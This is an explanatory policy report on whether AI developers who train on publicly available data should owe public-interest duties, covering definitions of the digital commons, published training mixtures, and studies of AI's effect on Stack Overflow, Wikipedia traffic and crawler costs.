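# Public-Interest Duties for AI Models Trained on Public Data

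## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models on huge amounts of text, computer code, images and sound. Much of this material comes from the open web, including encyclopedia articles, forum answers, news stories, scientific papers, and software that volunteers wrote and gave away. A number of politicians, scholars and civil-society groups argue that the companies owe the public something in return. Some want money, while others want access to the models, outside audits, or disclosure of safety risks. If required by law, each of these would be a public-interest duty, meaning an enforceable obligation to serve the public beyond what the market or ordinary law already requires.

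### The argument in steps

The US senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article for the New York Times in June 2026, compressed the case into one sentence: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." At full length the argument runs like this:

1. Developers train their models largely on material that the public made.
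2. Developers keep most of the return.
3. Whoever profits from a shared resource owes something to its makers or to the public.
4. The law should therefore impose duties on developers.

Each part of the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. The claims about training material and returns are factual, and evidence could in principle settle them. The claim about what a person who profits owes is moral. The conclusion is legal, and it needs more than the moral claim, because an obligation can be real even if no statute should enforce it, or if enforcing it by statute would do more harm than good.

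Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that today's generative models would not exist without content from freely shared collections. That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than "largely", because a necessary input can still be a small part of the whole. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements increasingly come from post-training, the refinement of a model for particular tasks after its initial training. If that continues, public material could remain indispensable while accounting for a shrinking part of what customers pay for.

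Developers dispute the claim about returns. Anthropic, which Concord Music Group is suing over copyright, told a US court in April 2026 that a ruling in its favour would "expand access to knowledge" (quoted in Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web*, 2026). A defendant's brief is not a measurement, but it does point to a gap in the argument. Revenue alone cannot show who keeps most of the return, because people who use a cheap or free chatbot also gain something, and somebody would have to estimate how much.

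Some critics of the moral claim accept most of the facts behind it. In *The Knowledge Concentration*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, shares the worry that AI is concentrating capability in a few hands. But he does not accept that learning from a text is stealing from it, and his remedy is to keep data open and build more AI of different kinds. Sanders, by contrast, says that the companies have "essentially" stolen the work of millions. Lisa Macpherson and Anna Tumadóttir (2026), writing for the non-profits Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, take a position between the two in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. They argue that the open web rested on a bargain, content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic, and that this bargain has broken down. They want policymakers to encourage developers to change course and, where necessary, to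 require it. Their argument does not require the public to own anything, but it fits a newspaper that relied on web traffic better than a programmer who answered strangers' questions for free.

The words "its makers or the public" also leave open which of the two is owed. Sanders describes the resource as the work of "mankind" but would pay the dividends to Americans, so a Wikipedia editor in Lagos who helped to make it would get nothing. Noroozian and colleagues face a similar difficulty because no single entity owns the commons, which leaves no obvious party to receive the support. The moral problem is therefore both whether public data creates obligations at all and, if it does, to whom they are owed. Huang and Siddarth (2023) raised the first question early, in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*.

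Finally, someone can accept all of this and still reject the proposed law. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with the goals of Sanders's plan for public ownership, but argues that public ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest" and that there are better ways to achieve those goals.

A duty can also be justified even if the argument from public training data fails. Sanders points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds. In the passage he quotes, the purpose of OpenAI's proposed fund is to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. That purpose would make just as much sense if OpenAI had written all its training data itself.

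### How training uses collected text

Programs called crawlers visit web pages and copy what they find, and engineers filter out duplicates and junk. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, as quoted in HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), defines a language model as one that represents language by the probability of each next word, given the words before it.

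Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The training program feeds in the first five words, and the model outputs a probability for every token that might follow. Say it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1. Engineers commonly measure the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3. If the probability were 0.5, the error would be about 0.7. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction reduces the error. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text, and nobody has to label the text beforehand because it already contains the correct next word.

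Training leaves the developer with a set of weights. PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate* notes, in its account of the US Copyright Office's report, that the weights reflect patterns in the training data and that developers often treat them as proprietary. The weights do not store the training documents, except that a model can memorize some passages. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* summarises the Office's view that the weights can then contain copies of those works.

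Two facts about this process matter to a drafter. First, training is hard to undo for a single contributor. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), a paper on creative archives, describes how members of TRANSFER can withdraw a work from the archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model already trained on it. Second, each page's influence mixes with that of all the rest, so nobody can reliably say what a given author contributed to a given answer. People draw opposite conclusions from this. In a July 2025 speech quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), President Trump argued that AI must be free to use the "pool of knowledge" without thousands of contract negotiations. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* starts from much the same difficulty but argues for collective payment, with the money going to the institutions that keep public information going, because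 tracing individual creators would cost too much. The difficulty of tracing is therefore an argument against paying each author individually, but not against collective payment.

### What the digital commons includes

The shared material is usually called the digital commons. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020) define it in *Digital commons* as data, information, culture and knowledge that people create or maintain online, and share in ways that prevent enclosure and let everyone build on the result. Wikipedia and free software are the standard examples. Noroozian and colleagues list discussion forums, digitized books and newspapers, open-source code, open-access science, and images and sounds, provided they are in the public domain or carry a free licence. They also include the volunteers, archives and museums that look after the collections.

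Other definitions differ in what they include. The French presidency of the Council of the European Union (2022) required shared production, maintenance and governance, and named Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap as examples. Macpherson and Tumadóttir use a much broader definition that includes "much online journalism".

Because of these differences, two people could look at the same training set and honestly disagree about whether most of it came from the commons. A Wikipedia article counts as part of the commons under every definition. A news story that its publisher owns but leaves free to read counts under Macpherson and Tumadóttir's definition, but not under the two narrower ones. A nineteenth-century novel that a library has scanned is on Noroozian and colleagues' list, but Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder treat the public domain as separate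 from the commons, which draws on it.

### A pasture, a radio frequency and an encyclopedia article

Economists classify resources by two properties. A resource is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can, at reasonable cost, keep others from using it. In *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, Cole and McGinnis trace both properties to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954. In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added the term "common-pool resource" for things that are rival but hard to exclude people from.

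The classic case is a pasture without a fence. The grass that one cow eats is gone for the others. A herder who adds a cow gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the loss, so every herder adds cows until the field is bare. The biologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. His pasture was "open to all", but Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, object that many shared pastures are held by a defined group that keeps outsiders out and limits its own herds. Either way, the case for a duty is easy to make, because each extra cow leaves less grass for the neighbours' herds.

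A radio frequency is rival because nearby stations that share it interfere with each other. *The Essential Ronald Coase* (Fraser Institute, 2023) gives the example of two nearby stations broadcasting on 93.1 megahertz, which leaves listeners unable to hear either one properly. Broadcasting doesn't use up the frequency, though, and when one station goes silent, the frequency is as good as before. Anyone with a transmitter can broadcast, so the law has to exclude people by licensing one station and forbidding the rest. The licence holder receives something that everyone else has lost. This is the starting point for treating US broadcasters as public trustees, who hold their frequencies on condition that they serve the public.

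The most important difference with an encyclopedia article is that a million people can read it, and a crawler can copy it for training, without leaving any less of it for other readers. Keeping people away is possible but unreliable. A site owner can post a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where not to go, but Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of scrapes ignore such instructions. Once copies of an openly licensed article are in circulation, there is little left to guard. Hess and Ostrom class common knowledge with sunsets as public goods, which are neither rival nor easy to exclude people from. The servers, however, have limited capacity, and heavy crawling can slow them for human readers. Noroozian and colleagues quote Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, as saying, "Our content is free, but our infrastructure is not."

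Training a model on an encyclopedia leaves the encyclopedia intact, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. This difference weakens a popular comparison, made by Sanders, between AI's raw material and the oil that pays for Norway's sovereign wealth fund. A duty on developers cannot rest on depletion of the content, but it could rest on the size of their gain or on another kind of harm. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder point out that a digital commons can still be harmed by pollution or a shortage of new contributions.

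The claim could also rest on enclosure, the conversion of a shared resource into one that a private party controls. English landowners did this to common fields from the thirteenth century on, and Open Future's *Paradox of Open* describes commercial models trained on the public internet as the latest instance. The parallel is loose because villagers lost the use of the fields, whereas developers restrict access to their models and readers can still use Wikipedia. Macpherson and Tumadóttir have better examples, such as exclusive contracts that restrict access to data that used to be more widely available. They also criticise publishers who block crawlers and demand licences, a defensive form of enclosure that can shut out researchers and archivists along with AI companies.

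### Four meanings of "public data"

People arguing about training data switch between four meanings of "public", usually without anyone noticing. Hess and Ostrom found a law dictionary that defines "public domain" both as land that the government owns and as something that has no owner and is free for anyone to use.

| Sense | What makes it public | Example | Who can set terms for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
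| Publicly reachable | Anyone online can open it | A news story without a paywall | Usually the copyright holder |
| Openly licensed | The copyright holder permits everyone to reuse it, often on conditions | A Wikipedia article | The copyright holder, through the licence |
| Public domain | Copyright has expired or never applied, or the holder has waived it | A Jane Austen novel | Nobody, as an owner |
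| Government-held | A public body holds it | Weather records; tax returns | The public body, within its legal powers |

The categories overlap only partly. Weather records may be government-held, reachable and in the public domain, but tax returns are government-held and should not be reachable. Some open licences require only credit, some forbid commercial use, and "copyleft" licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Even public-domain works can come with restrictions. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder describe libraries and museums that use their websites' terms to restrict reuse of scans of works whose copyright ran out long ago.

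Separating these senses reveals a tension in Sanders's case. He says that companies took books, songs and journalism without permission, and also that they built on a public resource. The first claim implies that the material had owners. If songwriters own the songs, the companies owe the songwriters, and the general public has no special claim to what is owed. If the resource is the facts and ideas that everyone shares, there was nobody to ask for permission. Creative Commons opposes any expansion of copyright because it holds that facts and ideas should stay free for everyone, including AI developers. It relies on reciprocity instead to secure something in return. It is still possible to argue for duties to the public, but anyone making that argument needs to specify which material it covers.

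### The duties, and the questions for a drafter

Proposals fall under four headings. An access duty requires a developer to let the public, researchers or competitors use a model or its components on stated terms. CC Signals, a Creative Commons framework through which creators can ask for open release of models that learn from their work, is similar but binds only developers who choose to honour it. An audit duty requires a developer to let an independent party check the model, its training data or the company's statements about them. A safety transparency duty requires a developer to disclose how it assesses and manages severe risks, including incidents. A payment duty requires a developer to hand over money or something worth money. For example, the bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026 would give the public 50% of the largest AI companies, according to his office's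 *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

It is tempting to begin with the duty and look for a justification afterwards. That tends to go wrong at the first hard detail: a drafter who has not decided whom developers owe, for instance, cannot say where a levy should go. The questions are easier in this order:

1. How much of the model comes from the commons, and on which definition of the commons?
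2. Does training harm the commons, or do developers only profit from it?
3. If developers owe something, why, and to whom: the people who made the material, the institutions that maintain it, or the public at large?
4. What does the state give the developer in exchange? Broadcasters receive exclusive frequencies and grant recipients receive money. A company that crawls the open web may have received neither.
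5. Which legal basis can carry the duty: a licence, a grant, a copyright exception, a contract or a general regulatory statute?
6. What exactly must the developer do, who checks, and what happens if it refuses?
7. Would the same duty stand on other grounds, such as safety or competition, if the argument from the commons fell away?

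## How to tell how much of a model comes from the commons

If a developer publishes its model's training mixture, a drafter can estimate the commons share by deciding which sources belong to the commons and adding up their shares of the training tokens. Few developers publish the mixture, and even when they do, the result varies widely depending on what the drafter counts.

### Mixtures that developers publish

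*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives one of the fullest lists of training sources. Ai2 lets anyone download the data as well as the models. In the main stage of training, 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, research papers in LaTeX format 0.9%, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.04%. Anyone online can open all of these sources, and Ai2's crawler for PDFs obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. If "commons" means publicly reachable, the share at this stage is about 100%.

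If "the commons" means material that is free to reuse, the same list of sources is not enough to work out its share. Wikipedia is openly licensed, so the share is at least 0.04%. Some of the crawled pages, papers and code also carry open licences, but *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) explains why they are hard to identify. Software can find a Creative Commons licence on a web page but cannot tell which item on the page it covers, so a news article with one openly licensed photograph may be classed as open. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed the copyright, but it has not identified which ones. A dataset's own licence may also mislead. Many people believe that Ai2's Dolma dataset is openly licensed because the collection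 carries an open licence, but that licence does not cover the texts inside it.

Other developers rely on the web to different degrees:

| Model | Stage of training | Share from general web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | Phase 1 | 92.6% |
| SmolLM3 | Stage 1 | 79.8% |
| Olmo 3 | Main pretraining | 76.1% |
| A.X K2 | Stage 1 | 69.9% |
| A.X K2 | Final stages | 10.5% |
| Soofi S | Phase 1 | 50.3% (English only) |
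| Soofi S | Phase 2 | 36.4% (English only) |

The figures for Marin and SmolLM3 come from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), and those for A.X K2 from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium built with federal money. The developers' categories don't match exactly. For example, the "English web" line for Soofi S includes a lot of text that models rewrote from web pages.

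A drafter who refers to a model's web share has to name the training stage, because the share can change during training. In A.X K2, it falls from 70% to about 10% because the developer saves more specialised material for the end. But stage 1 used 6.4 trillion tokens, while all the later stages together used under 1.8 trillion. If the developer kept to its planned mixture, the web supplied about 60% of all training tokens.

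Repeating text during training also changes its measured share. Ai2 had 137 billion tokens of GitHub code in its pool of candidate data but trained on 409 billion, repeating much of the code several times. Code was about 1.5% of the data Ai2 gathered but 6.9% of the data it trained on. The Soofi consortium repeated its best German web text, which was scarce, 8.4 times. Counting distinct text measures how much a developer took, while counting every repetition comes closer to measuring how much the training relied on it. A statute could reasonably use either count, but it has to specify which one.

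In 2020, OpenAI still published GPT-3's training mixture: 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up only 0.04% of the mixture for Ai2's Olmo 3. Both developers had roughly three billion tokens of it, but OpenAI repeated them and Ai2 added them to a far larger dataset, so the smaller share does not mean that Wikipedia became less useful.

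### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Little is known about the data used to train the most popular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Baack and colleagues. Google and Meta used to disclose more, but companies stopped, partly because of lawsuits. Laws in the EU and California now require summaries of training data, but these summaries don't have to include the percentages needed for this calculation.

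Outsiders can still find evidence that a particular source is in the training data. A site owner may see a developer's crawler in the server logs, which proves copying but not training. A model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word has almost certainly been trained on it, though perhaps from a copy on another site. News of a licensing deal shows that a developer bought an archive, but not how heavily it used the archive. Outsiders cannot use this evidence to calculate a source's share of the training data, because they do not know the total.

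Licensed archives are easy to classify when the developer discloses them. Soofi S trained on 193 million commercially licensed articles from German newspapers and trade journals, which made up 1.3% of its first training phase. But some of those articles may also have been free to read on the publishers' sites, where a crawler could have collected them again.

User data is a harder case, because the public created it but cannot access it. Huang and Siddarth cite DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that trained models on its users' images unless they opted out. User data can also shape a model without appearing in the training mixture. Ai2 used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, among its examples of good text when it built the software that graded web pages for quality.

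### Text that models write

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, is the hardest case. Some of it is based closely on identifiable sources. Soofi S trained on the German part of SYNTH, a dataset of over 41 billion words that a model expanded from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 700,000 words per article. Soofi S also trained on German translations of a dataset with more than 22 million reasoning questions and answers, which came from a version of Meta's Llama that had learned from another model, DeepSeek-R1. None of those answers comes from a particular web page, although both models had almost certainly learned from the web.

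It is unclear whether text written by a language model should count as commons-derived. If it counts whenever the model was trained on the commons, then nearly everything that a language model writes is commons-derived, and almost every developer scores close to 100%. By the same reasoning, a novel would be commons-derived because its author had read Wikipedia. But if only human originals count, a developer can lower its score by having a model paraphrase the crawl and then training on the paraphrase.

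A workable rule between the two could count synthetic text as commons-derived when the developer gave the generating model a particular commons text to rephrase, translate or expand. The developer would report other synthetic text separately and leave it out of the score. This rule depends on records of the source texts, which some developers already publish in outline. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists summaries, translations and tests that its developer derived from permissively licensed public code. A dataset's label is a poor substitute for such records. *MixtureVitae* (2025) presents a "permissive-first" dataset, but part of it is rephrased text from general web crawls.

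Reinforcement learning makes the calculation harder still. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in this second stage models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Typically the model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program rewards the ones that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. The task may come from a public forum or a paid expert, but the model generates most of the tokens. A score based only on pretraining leaves this stage out. For Olmo 3 that omission is small, since pretraining took over 90% of the computing, but a frontier developer may divide its computing differently.

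### Share of data and share of value

Even an exact figure for the share of training data that comes from the commons would not show how much of the model's value does, because a small amount of data can have a large effect. After the main stage of training Olmo 3, Ai2 trained it on another 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used in the main stage. This data combined Ai2's best general text with practice problems and question-and-answer pairs. Ai2 had kept such practice material out of the main stage partly because of its outsized effect on test scores. Huang and Siddarth asserted in 2023 that "much of the value comes from the commons", but they did not measure it.

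The closest thing to a measurement is a small experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

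That is weaker support for the commons argument than it first appears, because "better data" here means broader scrapes combined with better extraction and filtering, and engineers do the filtering, not the people who wrote the pages. The experiment also stopped at 10^19 computing operations, and frontier models use millions of times more.

Kaplan, writing about models of that size, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that people commonly use "algorithmic progress" for any saving in training compute, including savings from better data. If Kaplan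 uses the term that way, part of what he credits to algorithms belongs to data. His statement is also only about growth, and a model can still need an input that adds nothing to this year's improvement.

Researchers also disagree on the size of the effect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at between 16 and 60 for 2023 to 2025, using a different method that considers only the most compute-efficient models. It may not even be possible to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms cleanly. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques help little in small training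 runs and a great deal in large ones. The credit due to the algorithm therefore depends on how much compute the developer has.

Even with better experiments, it would be unclear how to divide credit among inputs that all need one another. Suppose a chatbot earns $90 and would earn nothing if it lacked any one of data, compute or algorithms. Removing the data costs $90, so by that test the data deserves credit for all $90. The same is true of compute and of algorithms, so the credits add up to $270.

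Economists have a standard way to avoid this, the Shapley value, which gives each input the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival. Here only the last input to arrive adds anything, and each of the three is last in a third of the orders, so each gets $30. If web pages and books are counted as two separate inputs, both necessary, there are four inputs with $22.50 each, and the total for data rises from $30 to $45 although the chatbot has not changed. A drafter who wants developers to pay in proportion to what the commons contributed will not find that proportion in the technical evidence and has to set the rate on some other basis.

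### Two invented models

The choice of definition matters most when a statute includes a percentage. In a hypothetical example, Model A belongs to a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general models) with $5 billion in annual revenue, and Model B is a small model from a university.

| | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web, not free to reuse | 60% | 0% |
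| Openly licensed or public domain | 5% | 100% |
| Licensed from owners | 15% | 0% |
| Synthetic | 20% | 0% |
| **Score if "commons" means publicly reachable** | 65% | 100% |
| **Score if "commons" means free to reuse** | 5% | 100% |

Suppose a law imposes a duty on every model that takes at least half of its training data from the commons. If the law defines the commons as data that is free to reuse, the university must comply and the $5 billion company is exempt. If it defines the commons as all data that is publicly reachable, both must comply, and the university still has the higher score. These scores exclude synthetic text. If A's developer made all its synthetic text by rephrasing crawled pages, the rule suggested above would raise A's score to 85% on the broad definition but leave it at 5% on the strict one.

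The strict definition also rewards the wrong behaviour, because the university could escape the duty by crawling copyrighted pages until less than half of its data was free to reuse. Open Source Initiative's *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI* raises a related worry about Common Corpus, a dataset of 500 billion words from sources whose copyright has expired. A policy that confines open datasets to such sources could entrench large companies, which can afford lawsuits and licensing deals that universities and small firms cannot. A duty that fell only on models like B would put universities and small firms at a further disadvantage.

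Percentages also don't show amounts. If A trained on 20 trillion tokens and B on one trillion, A's 5% and B's 100% both equal one trillion tokens of free material. A drafter who wants to cover A but not B would do better to use the broad definition and add a minimum revenue or training compute. Most large models would probably pass a broad test with a 50% threshold, so the minimum would mostly determine which models are covered, and it would hardly matter whether A's true score was 65% or 85%.

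## How to tell whether AI training harms the commons

Copying a text leaves the original intact, so anyone who claims that AI harms the digital commons has to show some other kind of damage. People may stop contributing, readers may stop visiting, crawlers may raise hosts' costs, or sites may close themselves to everyone. Machine-written text may also lower the quality of what remains. Researchers have studied all of these effects, and their results range from a 25% loss to a gain, with some showing no effect.

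### Training, crawling and deployment

Developers do three things that could cause harm. Crawling copies pages from a host's servers, training uses the copies to set a model's weights, and deployment offers the model to the public, as a chatbot or inside a search engine. One of these activities causes a given harm if the harm would disappear when the developer stopped that activity but continued the others. If Wikimedia mailed its files to a developer on hard drives, crawling would no longer load Wikimedia's servers, but the developer's chatbot would still compete for Wikipedia's readers. If the developer trained a model but never released it, Wikipedia would lose no readers to it.

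| Activity | Possible harm | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Server load, bandwidth bills, outages | Speed limits, bulk downloads, charges for heavy use |
| Training | Contributors leave because they object to the use of their work | Consent, opt-outs, something in return |
| Deployment | AI answers replace questions and visits; machine-written text spreads | Links to sources, payment for use in answers, labelling |

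People often blame training for harm that comes from deployment. For example, Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes them as summaries of supporting web pages, rather than answers from a model's memory alone. A site could therefore lose readers to an AI Overview even if Google had never trained on it. Since September 2023, site owners have been able to refuse training of Google's Gemini models with one line in robots.txt, but that line does not keep their sites out of AI Overviews (Liu, 2026, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*).

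### Whether people stop contributing

The best evidence of lost contributions comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, counted its weekly posts before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or by roughly 7,000 each year, and they fell by another 20,000 in the six months after the release.

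To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers used difference-in-differences. If one forum loses 30% of its posts while similar forums that ChatGPT could hardly affect lose 10%, the method attributes only the 20-point difference to ChatGPT. The comparison group included a Russian and a Chinese programming forum, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries, and two mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. By this measure, Stack Overflow lost 16% of its posts on average, and about 25% by the end of April 2023.

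The estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow could be too large. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that anything else that affected only Stack Overflow in those months would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The estimate could also be too small, because some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through VPNs and may have posted less as a result.

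In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of questions had disappeared from Stack Overflow by 2025, using an AI classifier to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But if the total number of questions fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too. The design is also weaker because it compares the site only with its own past, not with other forums.

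Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts received about the same votes after ChatGPT's release as before, which suggests that good posts were disappearing along with poor ones, at least in the first six months. The commons would lose little if the only posts to disappear were basic questions already answered in the archive.

Han and colleagues also found that the fall in easy questions came almost entirely from topics on which Stack Overflow already had a lot of material. We would expect this if models had learned to answer from the forum's archive, so it is some evidence that training contributed to the loss. However, popular topics also have more manuals, tutorials and public code, so a chatbot trained without Stack Overflow data might have drawn away many of the same questions.

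On Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki found no relative fall in posts to advice communities after ChatGPT's release. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants, over the same months. In the first six months after the release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. By 2024–25 the relative rise was 24%, but they do not attribute this to chatbots, because Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews.

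The study's most useful check for a drafter is a placebo test, which repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the effect should have been zero. Posts in "curiosity" communities, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but the test showed that these communities were already losing about 18% a year relative to the hobby ones. The drop therefore isn't clear evidence that people were asking a chatbot instead. Anyone who relies on a before-and-after graph should check the same graph around a date when nothing happened. Stack Overflow's decline is harder to dismiss this way because it sped up so abruptly.

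The evidence on Wikipedia's editors is mixed. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reports an immediate drop in activity on English Wikipedia when ChatGPT came out, but no lasting change in trend on the pages where editors coordinate their work beyond what changes in article editing would predict. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares new articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with new articles that don't. Edits to the similar articles hardly changed, while edits to the others rose. This difference could count as harm only if edits to the similar articles would otherwise have risen too.

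None of these studies isolates the effect of training, because they examine ChatGPT's release, which was a deployment. The closest thing to a test of training is a 2024 study by Peukert and colleagues, which Liu summarises. Photographers whose images went into an AI training dataset left their platform at a higher rate and uploaded less. They were presumably reacting to the use of their work rather than a loss of audience, so links in a chatbot's answers might not bring them back.

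### Whether readers stop visiting

Wikipedia's editors and donors start out as readers, so losing visits can harm it even though it sells no advertising. Huang and Siddarth borrow the term "paradox of reuse" for this danger, in which people use products built from the commons, stop visiting the commons, and so contribute less to it.

Wikimedia's traffic totals are hard to interpret. Movement Insights, a team at the Wikimedia Foundation, put monthly pageviews across all Wikimedia sites at 16.8 billion in June 2022, 19.4 billion in June 2024 and 18.0 billion in June 2025. Traffic was therefore higher well after ChatGPT's release than before it. But according to Pew Research Center, the foundation reported in October 2025 that human pageviews were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) called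 the decline "a structural shift" in its draft plan for 2026–27.

Visits to Wikipedia fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, according to the outside analytics company Similarweb, while Wikimedia's own count of pageviews rose. Visits and pageviews are different measures, but undetected bots may explain part of the gap. A writer in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), warns that Wikimedia's filters always miss a significant share of bots. The writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause of the decline, and thinks younger people now scroll through fragments instead of searching.

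Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 important articles in eight languages and found monthly views 26% lower than in 2016–2019. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell most, by 43% to 85%, which fits the theory that people take such questions to chatbots. But English views fell least of the eight languages, even though ChatGPT and Claude have many English-speaking users. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest cause, alongside social media, apps and changes in Google's search, but the comparison can't separate these causes because its baseline ends three years before ChatGPT.

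Google made AI Overviews standard for US users in May 2024, months before it did so in the European Union. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared search visits to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles before and after that date. They then repeated the comparison with French. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. The versions had not diverged comparably before May 2024.

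Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed an Overview for only some searches, so the effect on searches that did show one was probably larger. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a figure of 15%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the same study. Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

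Effects on individual searches look much bigger. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a randomized experiment in which the Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, without making users more satisfied. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a result on 8% of pages with an Overview and 15% of pages without one. This second comparison cannot show that Overviews caused the difference, because Google chooses which searches get one, and people may have clicked less on those searches anyway.

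Some studies find little or no loss. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found significantly lower pageviews after ChatGPT's release in only one of the 12 language editions it tested, Swedish. Reddit may even have gained from AI Overviews, which often link to it. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that the Overviews raised comments in the affected communities by 12%.

### What crawlers cost the hosts

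Unlike text, bandwidth and processing time are rival, meaning that one user's consumption leaves less for others. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the total bandwidth used to download images and video from Wikimedia grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, largely because of scrapers. Bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

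The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia stores copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers, so repeat requests for a popular article take few resources to serve. People tend to read the same articles at the same time, but a crawler works through everything, including pages nobody has opened for months. Requests for those pages must go to a core data centre, which uses more resources. If the two percentages are comparable, each bot pageview causes about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a human one.

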